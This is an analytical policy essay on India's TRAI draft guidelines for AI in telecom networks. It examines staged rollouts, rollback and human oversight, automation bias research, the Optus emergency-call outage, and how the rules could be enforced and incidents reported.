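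New versions need a staged rollout, in which the operator starts with a few cells and adds more if nothing goes wrong. The first group must be large enough to reveal a fault. Suppose each cell handles 500 calls in a busy hour, and a faulty version raises dropped calls from 0.5% to 0.9%. One cell would drop four or five calls instead of two or three, which could easily be chance, but ten cells would drop about 45 instead of 25, which is probably too large a difference to be chance. With 1,000 cells, engineers could see the difference within five minutes. The operator might therefore go from ten cells to 100, then 1,000, then all 10,000, and wait for at least one busy evening at each stage.

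Automatic rollback restores the previous version or settings if service gets worse by a set amount. It should compare the updated cells with similar cells that still run the old version, because a storm or a festival can increase dropped calls everywhere. Rollback could have reduced the two hours of trouble on that Monday evening to a few minutes, but it can't undo some harms, such as a failed emergency call. The old settings may be worse than the new ones if a flood has knocked out nearby sites since the update, so an engineer should be able to cancel a rollback.

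Limits and rollbacks work without a person intervening at the moment of danger, so they might not count as human oversight if TRAI takes the duty to monitor and intervene literally. But a person who had to approve each steering decision would either delay the network until it was useless or approve decisions without checking them. TRAI should state in the final text that automatic safeguards count if people have chosen and tested them, and if an engineer receives a warning whenever one acts.

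Alarms should alert engineers to the results of automated decisions, such as a rise in failed calls in one district, because nobody could follow an alert for every decision. Their value still depends on how well people respond.

Operators can log every decision, even though people have no time to read them all. At 200 bytes each, a day's 864 million decisions would take up about 173 gigabytes, which would fit on many laptops. Each record should include the time, the cell, the model version, the measurements the model used, and the setting before and after the change. If the operator recorded only the new setting, engineers could see what the software did but would struggle to explain or reverse it.

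Finally, a named person on duty needs the authority to stop the system. The designated officer approves systems before use, but may well be unavailable when one fails at night. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each, allowing for holidays and illness. A small provider with two engineers can't do this and would have to rely on tight limits on the system, automatic rollback and an engineer on call.

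The engineer on duty must be able to stop an AI system without finding a senior manager or getting the vendor's consent. Stopping a system that was working properly could slow the network for thousands of people, and an engineer who expects to be blamed for that may wait too long. The AI policy should therefore state when the engineer must stop the system, and protect anyone who follows it in good faith.

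### Overseeing a decision to disconnect a customer

An operator has far more time to decide whether to disconnect a customer. It can usually wait a few hours before acting against a suspected spammer, and a wrong disconnection can cut someone off from their bank. Disconnections should therefore require an employee's prior approval, and if no employee has reviewed the case, the customer should stay connected.

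Operators have few enough cases for an employee to review each one. From April to June, they barred or disconnected about 184,000 numbers and lines after complaints, or roughly 2,000 a day nationwide. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take about 63 eight-hour shifts a day across all operators. AI flags could increase this considerably. Operators warned 243,000 suspected senders in one week, and giving each the same check would have taken nearly 1,100 shifts a day. That would be expensive but feasible, and the threshold of five flagged numbers should remove some of the cases.

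The employee needs evidence as well as time. A screen that shows only "98% likely spam" above a confirm button gives the employee no basis for a decision. If it also showed the calling pattern and the customer's history, the employee might recognise a clinic that sends appointment reminders. The employee must also have the authority to refuse to confirm, and should record the reason for each decision. The Pioneer reports that Lahoti named the ability to review automated decisions as a key consideration in regulating AI, along with consumer impact, accountability, security and grievance handling.

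Some fraud happens too quickly for an employee to approve the response first. A criminal who takes over someone's phone number may be able to empty a bank account within minutes. Software could suspend the number immediately, but the suspension would end after two hours unless an employee confirmed it. The operator would need enough reviewers to meet that deadline, because a suspension that wasn't reviewed in time would end even if the fraud was real.

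Reversing a wrong decision may involve several companies, because the new spam rules can lead every operator to bar the same sender. If one operator clears a customer, it must tell the others, or the customer may remain barred elsewhere. If the fraud model fails, the fallback is simpler than in traffic steering, because employees can return to complaints and manual checks. More fraud will get through for a while, but customers will keep their service.

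### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds

The European Union is more specific about what overseers must be able to do. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
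- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system through a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The words "safe state" are especially useful for telecom because stopping the software leaves its last settings in place. If an engineer stops the steering software while the handover margins between two cells are at −3 dB in both directions, phones will keep bouncing between them. A safe stop would also have to restore fallback settings that the operator knows work.

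Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every decision. A provider could therefore reasonably argue for using limits and rollback to oversee a loop that takes milliseconds. The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. TRAI could similarly require two people to confirm a decision to bar every line of a hospital or a bank.

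The Act also splits the duty of oversight between the provider and the company using the system, whereas TRAI's draft, as reported, places it all on the operator. Under the Act, the provider must build in the controls or specify those that the company using the system should add. Article 26 requires that company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under TRAI's draft, the operator would have to obtain a stop control and a way to restore earlier settings through its contract with the vendor.

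TRAI's draft oversight duty seems broader than the EU's but less precise. It reportedly covers every AI system, whereas Article 14 covers only high-risk ones and might not apply to traffic steering. For the high and medium tiers, TRAI could adopt a list like the EU's of what human overseers must be able to do. For low-risk systems, it could ask only that people can check and correct the output.

Lahoti might worry about too much detail, since he warned in September against excessive prescription and regulation that ties the industry to one architecture. He also warned against leaving new technology outside the rules until problems appear. A list of abilities would fit both concerns, because each operator could choose its own technology. It would also give the operator something definite to test, such as how long an engineer on a night shift takes to stop the traffic model and restore the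 old settings.

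## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

An oversight duty works only if the person responsible notices an error, can correct it, and does so before it causes serious harm. Being able to stop a traffic model within two minutes is little use if nobody notices for half a day that it is failing. Many errors can get through even when people do fairly well at each step. If engineers notice 80% of a model's serious errors, can correct 90% of those, and make 70% of the corrections in time, they deal with only about half of the errors (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504).

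### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that check software for security flaws, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an employee disconnects a clinic because the system wrongly labelled it spam. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the system failed to flag, as when an engineer overlooks a district with no working service because no alarm has sounded.

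With alarm fatigue, almost the reverse happens. People who receive many false alarms start to respond slowly or stop responding. Suppose monitoring software checks each of 10,000 cells every 15 minutes, or 960,000 checks a day, and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. Engineers would get 960 false alarms a day. If the software also flagged ten real faults a day, about 99% of the alarms would be false, and engineers would have to open about 97 alarms to find each real fault.

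The same engineer can have both problems, ignoring alarms that sound and assuming all is well when none do. Raising the alarm threshold reduces fatigue but makes the software miss more faults.

### Experiments with people who review AI advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 to test human oversight of AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how well each had performed. The researchers paid each professional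 according to the results of one of the choices they made.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" one that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

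Even with this warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Participants who chose without either system favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, while the generic system led people to discriminate against women and Italians.

Participants didn't follow either system very closely, so automation bias alone doesn't explain the result. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject automated advice. The participants rejected a lot of useful advice and still picked up some of the generic system's bias. A phone company therefore can't assume its fraud reviewers are catching the model's mistakes just because they often overrule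 it.

The stakes were small, since participants earned only a few euros, and choosing between profiles is very different from running a network. The follow-up interviews are probably more relevant to telecom. Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions turned out well. When fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. An employee whose managers want fewer spam complaints might feel the same pressure to confirm a doubtful disconnection.

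The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct the system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If employees can confirm a disconnection with one click but have to fill in a form to refuse it, they will be more likely to approve wrong ones.

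Experts may be better than other people at catching an automated system's errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer.

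In many of these experiments, people decide whether to accept a recommendation, so the experiments mostly test errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, found automation bias of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, but did not test errors of omission. Engineers watching an automated network need to avoid both kinds of error, because they may have to notice a fault without any recommendation or alarm.

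### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and by helping agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the damage those algorithms cause.

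Green's point about responsibility applies only partly to TRAI's draft, because the operator would be responsible for its AI whatever the employee in charge did. His point about false reassurance applies more directly, since a designated officer might approve a weak fraud model because an employee will confirm each case, without asking how many mistakes that employee is likely to catch.

Green wanted government agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suited the decision and that evidence supported the planned form of human oversight. He did not conclude that governments should simply remove the people. He wrote about government decisions, which have more in common with disconnecting a customer than with routing network traffic, but requiring evidence makes sense for both.

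### The Optus emergency-call outage

There is much less evidence on how well engineers supervise AI in telecom networks. The reported results of the SoftBank and Ericsson trial, for instance, don't show whether engineers would have noticed a bad decision by the scheduler. A failure at the Australian operator Optus in September 2025 did not involve AI, but it shows that trained staff can miss a serious fault for hours. Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former head of an infrastructure company.

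TelSoc, an Australian telecom association, reproduces an account of the review from the trade publication CommsDay. Optus had asked Nokia, which ran its network operations, to upgrade a firewall in South Australia. An Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment first as a precaution, although engineers had not done so in the six previous upgrades of that type. This was safe only if the equipment's traffic was diverted, and the instructions didn't clearly include that step. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that omitted it, and nobody caught the problem in three peer reviews.

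Nokia also rated the change as having "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review that might have shown the rating was wrong. The same could happen wherever risk tiers decide how much oversight a system gets.

| 18 September 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Nokia locks the gateway. Ordinary calls find another route, but most emergency calls through it fail |
| Minutes later | A first alert sounds, and Nokia's engineers attribute it to the planned work |
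| About half an hour after that | A second alert sounds. Optus asks Nokia whether the work caused it, but nobody investigates further |
| After the work | Engineers check the network but miss a rise in failed calls |
| From 10:13 a.m. | Five customers tell Optus that they can't reach the emergency number. Call-centre staff follow their script and don't escalate the reports |
| 1:31 p.m. | The South Australian ambulance service alerts Optus, which then tests emergency calls |
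| 1:51 p.m. | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:20 p.m. | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |

Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 455 failed, an average of about one every two minutes. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that the failures were linked to two deaths.

Optus took more than 13 hours to recognise the fault. The order that fixed it came about 50 minutes after the ambulance service's warning, so a faster stop button would have saved very little time.

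Optus tracked emergency calls only as a national total, which made the fault hard to see. Telstra, which answers emergency calls for all Australian networks, did not notice it either. It told a parliamentary inquiry that it answers about 32,000 calls a day, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. At that average rate it would expect roughly 18,700 calls in 14 hours, so the 455 missing calls were 2.4% of the total. Telstra said the change was within normal variation.

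Among the Optus customers affected by the fault, however, three out of four calls failed. If test calls through the same gateway had also had a 75% chance of failing, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of three would have failed. Regular test calls in each region could therefore have revealed within minutes a fault that was not visible in the national figures all day.

People disagree about why the engineers dismissed the alerts. Schott blamed "a lack of care about a critical service" and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post by an author with experience of software incidents, objects that the engineers carried out the chosen procedure exactly as written. It also criticises the review for not examining why the alerts looked harmless at the time. Equipment often triggers alerts while engineers work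 on it, so the engineers may have learned to ignore them.

The blog's criticism is largely right, because telling engineers to take more care doesn't help them distinguish a harmless alert from a serious one, whereas requiring a test call before anyone dismisses an alert would. But the review also found the national monitoring inadequate, described Optus's relationship with Nokia as transactional, and suggested that poor morale offshore might discourage staff from challenging errors. The news agency AAP reports that Optus accepted all 21 recommendations and that its board planned financial penalties and possibly dismissals. Punishing individuals could worsen morale if it makes engineers afraid to report doubts.

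Optus also badly underestimated the damage at first. It told DITRDCSA, the federal communications department, that up to ten emergency calls might have failed. The department learned the full impact about a day later. Under TRAI's draft, an operator relying on such an early estimate might rate an incident's severity too low and not report it.

The legal consequences are still undecided. In July 2026 Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus Mobile to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call duties (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach.

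### When people do catch errors

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine mentions cases where human oversight worked, such as people taking over self-driving cars in danger and British child welfare experts correcting an algorithm's bad advice. It also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the task and on how the organisation sets it up.

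Training should therefore include practice at catching errors as well as an explanation of how a model works. Fraud reviewers could practise on old cases where the operator knows who was innocent, and find out after each one whether they were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends training, guidance on when to override a system, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. One course may not be enough, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier behaviour.

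Reviewers also need enough time to examine the evidence, since nobody can read a customer's calling history in ten seconds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among people who examine tissue samples, notes that research disagrees about whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

Independent information gives people something to compare with the AI system's output. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance. A fraud reviewer could look at the calling pattern and record a decision before seeing the model's score. This would be slower, so an operator might use it only for cases where the decision could cut off a business or hospital. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance, but they tend to reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the whole task.

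A telecom operator could get independent information from test calls and customer reports that don't pass through the AI system under review. It might also use a second AI model to supervise the first. But *Trusting the Tool* investigates whether language models also rely too much on assurances from other software, so the operator would need to test the second model too.

People who see a problem need the authority to act on it. At Optus, five customers described the fault accurately, but the staff's script focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger. Call-centre staff need a way to get an engineer to make a test call when a customer can't reach the emergency services, though they don't need the power to shut down a core network.

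An operator can test its human oversight by planting errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. An operator could add 50 invented cases of innocent customers wrongly flagged for fraud to its reviewers' queue, set up so that no real customer could lose service. If the reviewers cleared 35 of them, their detection rate would be 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

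The test should also include obvious fraud, because a reviewer who cleared everybody would catch every planted error. If 1,000 real cases included 100 innocent customers, and reviewers cleared 70% of the innocent customers and 10% of the fraudsters, they would disconnect 30 innocent customers and leave 90 fraudsters connected. The operator could then decide whether those results were acceptable, which it can't do if it knows only that a person reviewed every case.

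Testing engineers is harder because nobody should plant a dangerous fault in a live network. The operator could instead replay a past failure on a copy of the monitoring system during a night shift and measure how long the engineers take to notice it and choose the right response.

Of these conditions, the press reports of TRAI's draft come closest to mentioning authority, because the duty to intervene that Kumar describes implies some power to correct or stop a system. According to Free Press Journal, the incident and complaint databases must support investigation and mitigation. They could also supply training cases and some independent evidence of errors, but the reports don't mention a duty to use them that way. The reports also don't mention training for overseers, a minimum time for reviews, or tests with planted errors.

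TRAI could fill much of this gap by extending validation from the software to the people who review its output. Before deploying a high-risk system that relies on human review for safety, and every year afterwards, an operator would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Under that rule, a telecom operator whose reviewers failed the test would have to stop the system from disconnecting customers or changing the network until it had a safeguard that worked.

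## What would make operators keep to the rules

An operator would be tempted to ignore the rule if it had to switch off a profitable AI system because the system's reviewers had failed a test. TRAI's power to stop the operator depends on the rule's legal form. TRAI has called its document "guidelines", and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997 sets no penalty for ignoring guidelines.

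### Guidelines, directions and regulations

The Act gives TRAI stronger tools. TRAI can make regulations, which go before Parliament, and issue directions, which order service providers to do something specific. Section 29 sets a fine of up to ₹100,000 for a first violation of a direction and up to ₹200,000 for a later one, plus up to ₹200,000 for each day a violation continues. These amounts may be out of date. PRS Legislative Research (2026) describes a bill, introduced in March 2026, to revise offences and penalties in 80 central Acts, but it is unclear whether the TRAI Act is one of them.

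TRAI also attaches charges called financial disincentives to some of its orders and regulations. In 2026 it introduced graded amounts, a cap on the total and interest on late payment, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Notifies 72nd Tariff Amendment, Revises Penalty Framework for Telecom Operators* (2026).

None of the published accounts of the AI draft mentions a fine or a disincentive, or names the section of the Act that TRAI is relying on. The official statement reported by IANS gives only a policy reason, which is to apply the *India AI Governance Guidelines* consistently in telecom. Those guidelines rely mostly on voluntary measures. Free Press Journal calls human oversight and incident reporting "mandatory" in its headline but says in the article that the proposals are not yet binding. Publishing a final version would not by itself make them binding.

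TRAI has used a direction for AI before. Its February 2026 direction on sharing AI spam data gave operators 30 days to comply, Indian Infrastructure reported. In March 2023, it directed operators to report any outage that cuts off a whole district for more than four hours. They must report it within 24 hours of its start and explain the cause within 72 hours of restoring service.

The regulator might not be able to turn the whole AI draft into a direction. Section 13 of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997 allows directions only on the matters in section 11(1)(b), which include quality of service, interconnection between networks and compliance with licence terms. A duty to report AI failures that interrupt service fits easily under quality of service, but a duty to set up a committee under a senior executive fits less well, and an operator might challenge it in court.

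Regulations are not subject to that limit, and a recent judgment makes them easier to enforce. In July 2026 the Supreme Court held that TRAI may issue directions to make companies comply with its regulations, while a separate tribunal must decide contractual disputes, according to Supreme Court Observer's *TRAI's Power to Enforce Telecom Regulations* (2026). The case began when Polimer Cable Network allegedly cut off the television signals of four small cable companies in Tamil Nadu. Under this ruling, if TRAI put its AI duties into a regulation, it could order an operator to comply and seek a fine if the operator refused, but the ruling is much less help in enforcing guidelines.

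Regulations can also be struck down in court. In 2016 the Supreme Court overturned a TRAI regulation that made operators pay customers one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day. COAI, the operators' association, had argued that operators would have to pay even for calls that dropped through no fault of their own, and the Court found the rule arbitrary. A regulation that fined operators for every AI error might also be struck down, but one that fined them for hiding errors would be easier to defend.

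### What the Telecommunications Act 2023 adds

The Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the central government impose much larger penalties. An operator can face a penalty of up to ₹50 million for a severe breach of the terms of its authorisation, and the government can suspend or revoke the authorisation in serious cases.

Whether operators must follow the AI guidelines depends on the terms of their licence or authorisation. The standard telecom licence binds them to TRAI's orders, directions and regulations, but does not mention guidelines. The government could make the guidelines binding by making compliance a condition of authorisation. This would not be a big change, because the government has already used the Telecommunications Act, 2023 to notify the Telecommunication Engineering Centre's standard for recording AI incidents.

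Guidelines would still have some effect without any of this. Section 12 of the TRAI Act lets the regulator demand information from service providers and inspect their documents. TRAI could ask an operator for a list of its AI systems and their risk tiers, and for an explanation if there was no list. A large operator has many other matters before TRAI and would probably prefer not to admit that it had no list. A small provider that rarely hears from TRAI has less reason to worry about being asked.

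### What TRAI would learn about incidents

The draft's main outside check on operators is a duty to report critical and high-severity AI incidents to TRAI, in a format and by a deadline that TRAI would set. TRAI has not yet set the deadlines or the severity criteria, according to Free Press Journal, and no other published account gives them.

The criteria matter because reasonable thresholds can select entirely different incidents. The table shows three hypothetical incidents and three possible tests for whether an operator must report them. A customer-hour is one customer affected for one hour.

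| Incident | At least 100,000 customers affected | At least 500,000 customer-hours | Any inhabited area without service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's bad advice leaves 50,000 scattered customers without service for 12 hours | no | yes | no |
| A traffic model slows data for 2 million customers for 20 minutes | yes | yes | no |
| Energy-saving software leaves a village of 300 people without service for 9 hours | no | no | yes |

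The 2023 outage direction would cover none of them, because the chatbot's victims don't make up a district, the slow data lasts only 20 minutes, and a village is too small. TRAI would do best to require a report if an incident meets any one of several tests, including at least one for harm to a small number of people. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, similarly recommends classifying harm by several factors, including type, severity and scope.

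A single reporting deadline would also work badly. Engineers may know within an hour that a district has lost service but need days to establish that a model caused it. If the deadline is counted only from when the operator confirms that AI was responsible, an operator can delay the report by investigating slowly. TRAI could ask for a short notice soon after any serious disruption that an AI system might have contributed to, and a full account later.

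The format for incident reports is closer to settled. Bansal (2025) reported in *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* that the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) had released its incident standard. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, the draft had fields for the AI application involved, the cause, the location and the severity of harm. TRAI could adopt those fields and add the system's risk tier and model version.

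Moderate and low-severity incidents would stay in the operator's database. That is sensible for most of them, but it could hide a pattern across operators. If four operators used the same vendor's fraud model and each recorded ten moderate incidents a year, none would have to tell TRAI, and nobody would see all 40. A quarterly count by product and type of failure would reveal the pattern with little extra work.

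The complaints database could reveal problems missing from the incident database, because its entries start with customers. If 3,000 people complained in one week that an operator had suspended their SIM cards without reason, and the incident database had no entry for that week, an inspector who compared the two would know to look into the suspensions. But customers can't usually tell whether software or an employee made a decision, and may complain only that their phone has stopped working. The operator would need to mark every decision that an AI system made or recommended, so that staff could link complaints to those decisions.

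### Can operators be trusted to classify themselves?

The case for self-governance rests on three premises:

1. Operators know their own systems best.
2. They will classify those systems honestly.
3. If they don't, somebody will find out.

There is a reasonable case for having operators oversee their own use of AI. An outside inspector would need months to learn what an operator's engineers already know about their network. Operators also lose money and customers when the network fails, so their interest in preventing such failures is close to the public's.

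Operators know their own systems best, but sometimes not well enough to know whom they harm. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, give an example from the O-RAN Alliance about beamforming, in which an antenna aims its signal at particular phones. Engineers train a model mostly on data from people moving along one diagonal of a square area, then test it on more data from the same people. The model passes, but once in use it gives worse service to everyone away from the diagonal, and the operator's standard tests can't show this. The operator may know even less about software from a vendor.

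Whether an operator classifies its systems honestly depends partly on what it gains from a low risk tier. The reported duties are the same for every tier, but a low tier would probably still save the operator work, because its own AI policy is likely to require more tests and more reviewers for high-risk systems. TRAI might also add duties for high-risk systems later, or inspect them first. And if a system causes a disaster, the operator might prefer not to have a document on file that calls it high risk.

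Suppose a high-risk rating costs an operator ₹4 million a year more than a medium one, and TRAI has a 10% chance each year of catching a false rating. An operator that cared only about money would rate the system honestly only if the penalty exceeded ₹40 million (4 million / 0.1). The fine for a first violation of a direction is ₹100,000, which is 1/400 of that amount.

The daily fine could be more useful, since it comes to ₹73 million over a year, but it accrues only while an operator is violating a direction. If TRAI found a false rating and then directed the operator to correct it, the operator could do so the next morning and keep everything it had saved. A general direction on how all operators must classify their systems would work better, because a false rating would violate it from the first day. The ₹50 million maximum under the 2023 Act would also be enough in this example if the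 government treated the breach as severe.

Operators are probably more likely to talk themselves into a convenient risk rating than to lie outright. A team that wants to launch a product by March will find it easy to believe that the product is medium risk. Three honest operators placed the same emergency-location system in three different tiers, which shows how much room for judgment they would have. An operator could try all three scoring methods and pick the result that is cheapest to comply with, without entering a false score. The temptation is strongest where the harm falls on customers and the company loses little, as with a wrongly suspended SIM.

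The weakest part of the argument is detection. Under the draft as reported, TRAI would learn of a bad rating mainly through a serious incident, and the operator decides how serious an incident is. Suppose a wrongly rated system has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, the operator recognises AI as the cause in 60% of cases and rates the severity high enough to report in half of those, and TRAI asks about the risk tier in half of the reported cases. TRAI would then have a 1.5% chance of discovering the bad rating each year (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the penalty needed to deter bad ratings would rise to about ₹270 million.

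These numbers are invented, but the missing severity criteria would affect any version of the calculation, because an operator can't be caught breaking a threshold that doesn't exist. Newspapers and rival companies will notice when a city loses service, whatever the operator reports, but they won't notice when a model gives slightly worse service to the same villages for three years.

### Audits, published tiers and inspections

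Outside auditors could check an operator's ratings. At a hypothetical ₹1 million per system, auditing all 200 of a large operator's AI systems would cost ₹200 million a year, while auditing only the 20 rated high risk would cost ₹20 million. Under the cheaper plan, a system with a falsely low rating would never be audited, so auditors would have to examine some systems from the lower tiers as well. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays may also be lenient to keep the client. TRAI could assign auditors itself, but it would then have to check their competence and settle disputes about fees.

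Publishing the tiers would cost much less. If each operator published a list of what its AI systems do and their risk tiers, researchers and consumer groups could ask why one company rated its SIM-suspension software high risk and another rated its own medium. The main objection is that a detailed list would help attackers choose a target. Operators could publish the purpose and tier of each system and give the vendor, version and location only to TRAI.

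TRAI could also inspect a random sample. Suppose an operator has 180 systems in the medium and low tiers, and 18 of them belong in the high tier. If TRAI inspected 20 at random, it would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 18. If only three were wrongly rated, the chance would fall to about 30%. Random inspections would therefore deter an operator that routinely underrated its systems, but could easily miss one that did so for a few valuable products. TRAI could improve its chances by always inspecting systems that can disconnect customers or shut down cells by themselves, whatever their tier.

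Inspecting each of the four largest operators 20 times a year would mean 80 inspections. If each took an inspector ten working days, the work would occupy about four full-time inspectors. A national regulator can afford that, although people who understand both radio networks and machine learning are hard to hire on a government salary.

Agarwal and Nene suggest testing equipment that contains AI for fairness and robustness before operators buy it. These tests would be added to those for electrical interference, safety and security, which telecom equipment in India must already pass. Small providers would benefit most, because they can't afford to test a vendor's product thoroughly. But a certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested, and a vendor may release several new versions a year. Testing every version would delay security fixes, but if only the first were tested,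 operators would know little about the version they were using.

All these remedies could make operators more secretive if honesty mainly brings punishment. Agarwal and Nene say that companies don't report incidents partly because they fear reputational damage and regulatory reprisals. An operator that reported 40 incidents could also look worse than a rival that reported two, even if the rival had checked less carefully. Agarwal and Nene recommend legal protection for companies that report in good faith, a shared database that hides their identities, and penalties for companies that fail to report.

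That combination is roughly right. TEC's draft standard, according to Digital Watch, also put learning from incidents ahead of penalising those who report them. But reporting an incident should not protect an operator from claims for the harm it caused. Otherwise, a customer who lost money through a wrong disconnection would have no claim if the operator had reported it. Since an amendment in February 2025, TRAI's spam rules have included charges of ₹200,000 to ₹1 million for operators that misreport the number of spam cases. A similar charge for concealing an AI incident would punish dishonesty without punishing every error.

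### Overlap with other Indian rules

An AI failure can already trigger a report under several laws.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions, 2022 | A cyber security incident, including an attack on an AI system | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | 6 hours |
| Telecom cyber security rules, 2024 | An event with real or potential risk to telecom cyber security | Central government | 6 hours |
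| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | A personal data breach | Data Protection Board and the people affected | Without delay, with details to the Board within 72 hours |
| TRAI outage direction, 2023 | A district without service for more than 4 hours | TRAI | 24 hours |
| TRAI's AI draft, 2026 | A critical or high-severity AI incident | TRAI | Not yet defined |

The data protection duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from May 2027 under rules that the government notified in November 2025.

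Suppose an attacker corrupts the data behind a fraud model, obtains customer records and causes the operator to cut off a whole district for five hours. If the draft and the data protection duties were in force, the operator would have to report the incident under all five rules while its engineers were still trying to restore service. An article in Jus Corpus, an Indian law journal, warns that operators may not know which authority to report to, and that disclosure will be inconsistent as a result.

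Many other failures would trigger only TRAI's new reporting duty. For example, a traffic model might slowly get worse and give a region poor service for six months without any attack, leak of personal data or complete loss of service in a district. Agarwal and Nene, who work for the telecom department and a defence ministry institute but write in a personal capacity, examined India's cyber security, telecom and data protection laws and found that none requires this kind of failure to be reported.

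According to Khaitan & Co's note on the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the committee behind the national guidelines concluded that existing laws could deal with a substantial share of AI risks, and recommended looking for gaps and filling them with targeted amendments. Agarwal and Nene found one such gap, which usefully qualifies the committee's conclusion, although existing law does cover attacks and leaks fairly well. They wanted to fill the gap by expanding the rules under the Telecommunications Act, which would bind operators in a way that guidelines may not.

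TRAI could avoid most of the duplication by accepting a copy of a report the operator has already sent elsewhere, with a page added about the AI system. A single government website that passed each report to the right authorities would be better, but at least three bodies would have to agree to it, and operators shouldn't have to wait for that before TRAI sets its own criteria.

### What operators and others have argued

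No comments on the draft from operators, COAI, vendors, consumer groups or lawyers appear to be public yet. TRAI usually publishes submissions after a consultation closes, and it seems to have extended this one beyond 27 November. Legal commentary has started to appear. One example, *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026), links the draft to the seven principles of the national guidelines, but it is an article for lawyers, not a submission to TRAI.

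In its response to TRAI's 2022 consultation, Reliance Jio's licensed company argued that TRAI should consider recommending anything only after an advisory body had helped sector regulators get developers of high-risk AI to adopt agreed principles (RJIL, 2022). The best reason for this order is that sector regulators who act before any principles exist may each invent their own, and a company that works in several sectors then has to satisfy them all. By 2026 much of what Jio asked for had happened. India has national principles and an AI Governance Group, and TRAI presents its draft as a way to apply those principles. Jio would therefore find it hard to repeat this objection, though it may have new ones.

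COAI (2022) told the same consultation that AI was still at a very nascent stage in telecom and other sectors. That was a fair reason to wait then, but it no longer is, now that operators' filters flag about 253 million calls a day. According to TRAI (2026), COAI's director general was among the speakers at TRAI's January 2026 event who called for more collaboration on secure deployment. That call is compatible with almost any position on binding rules.

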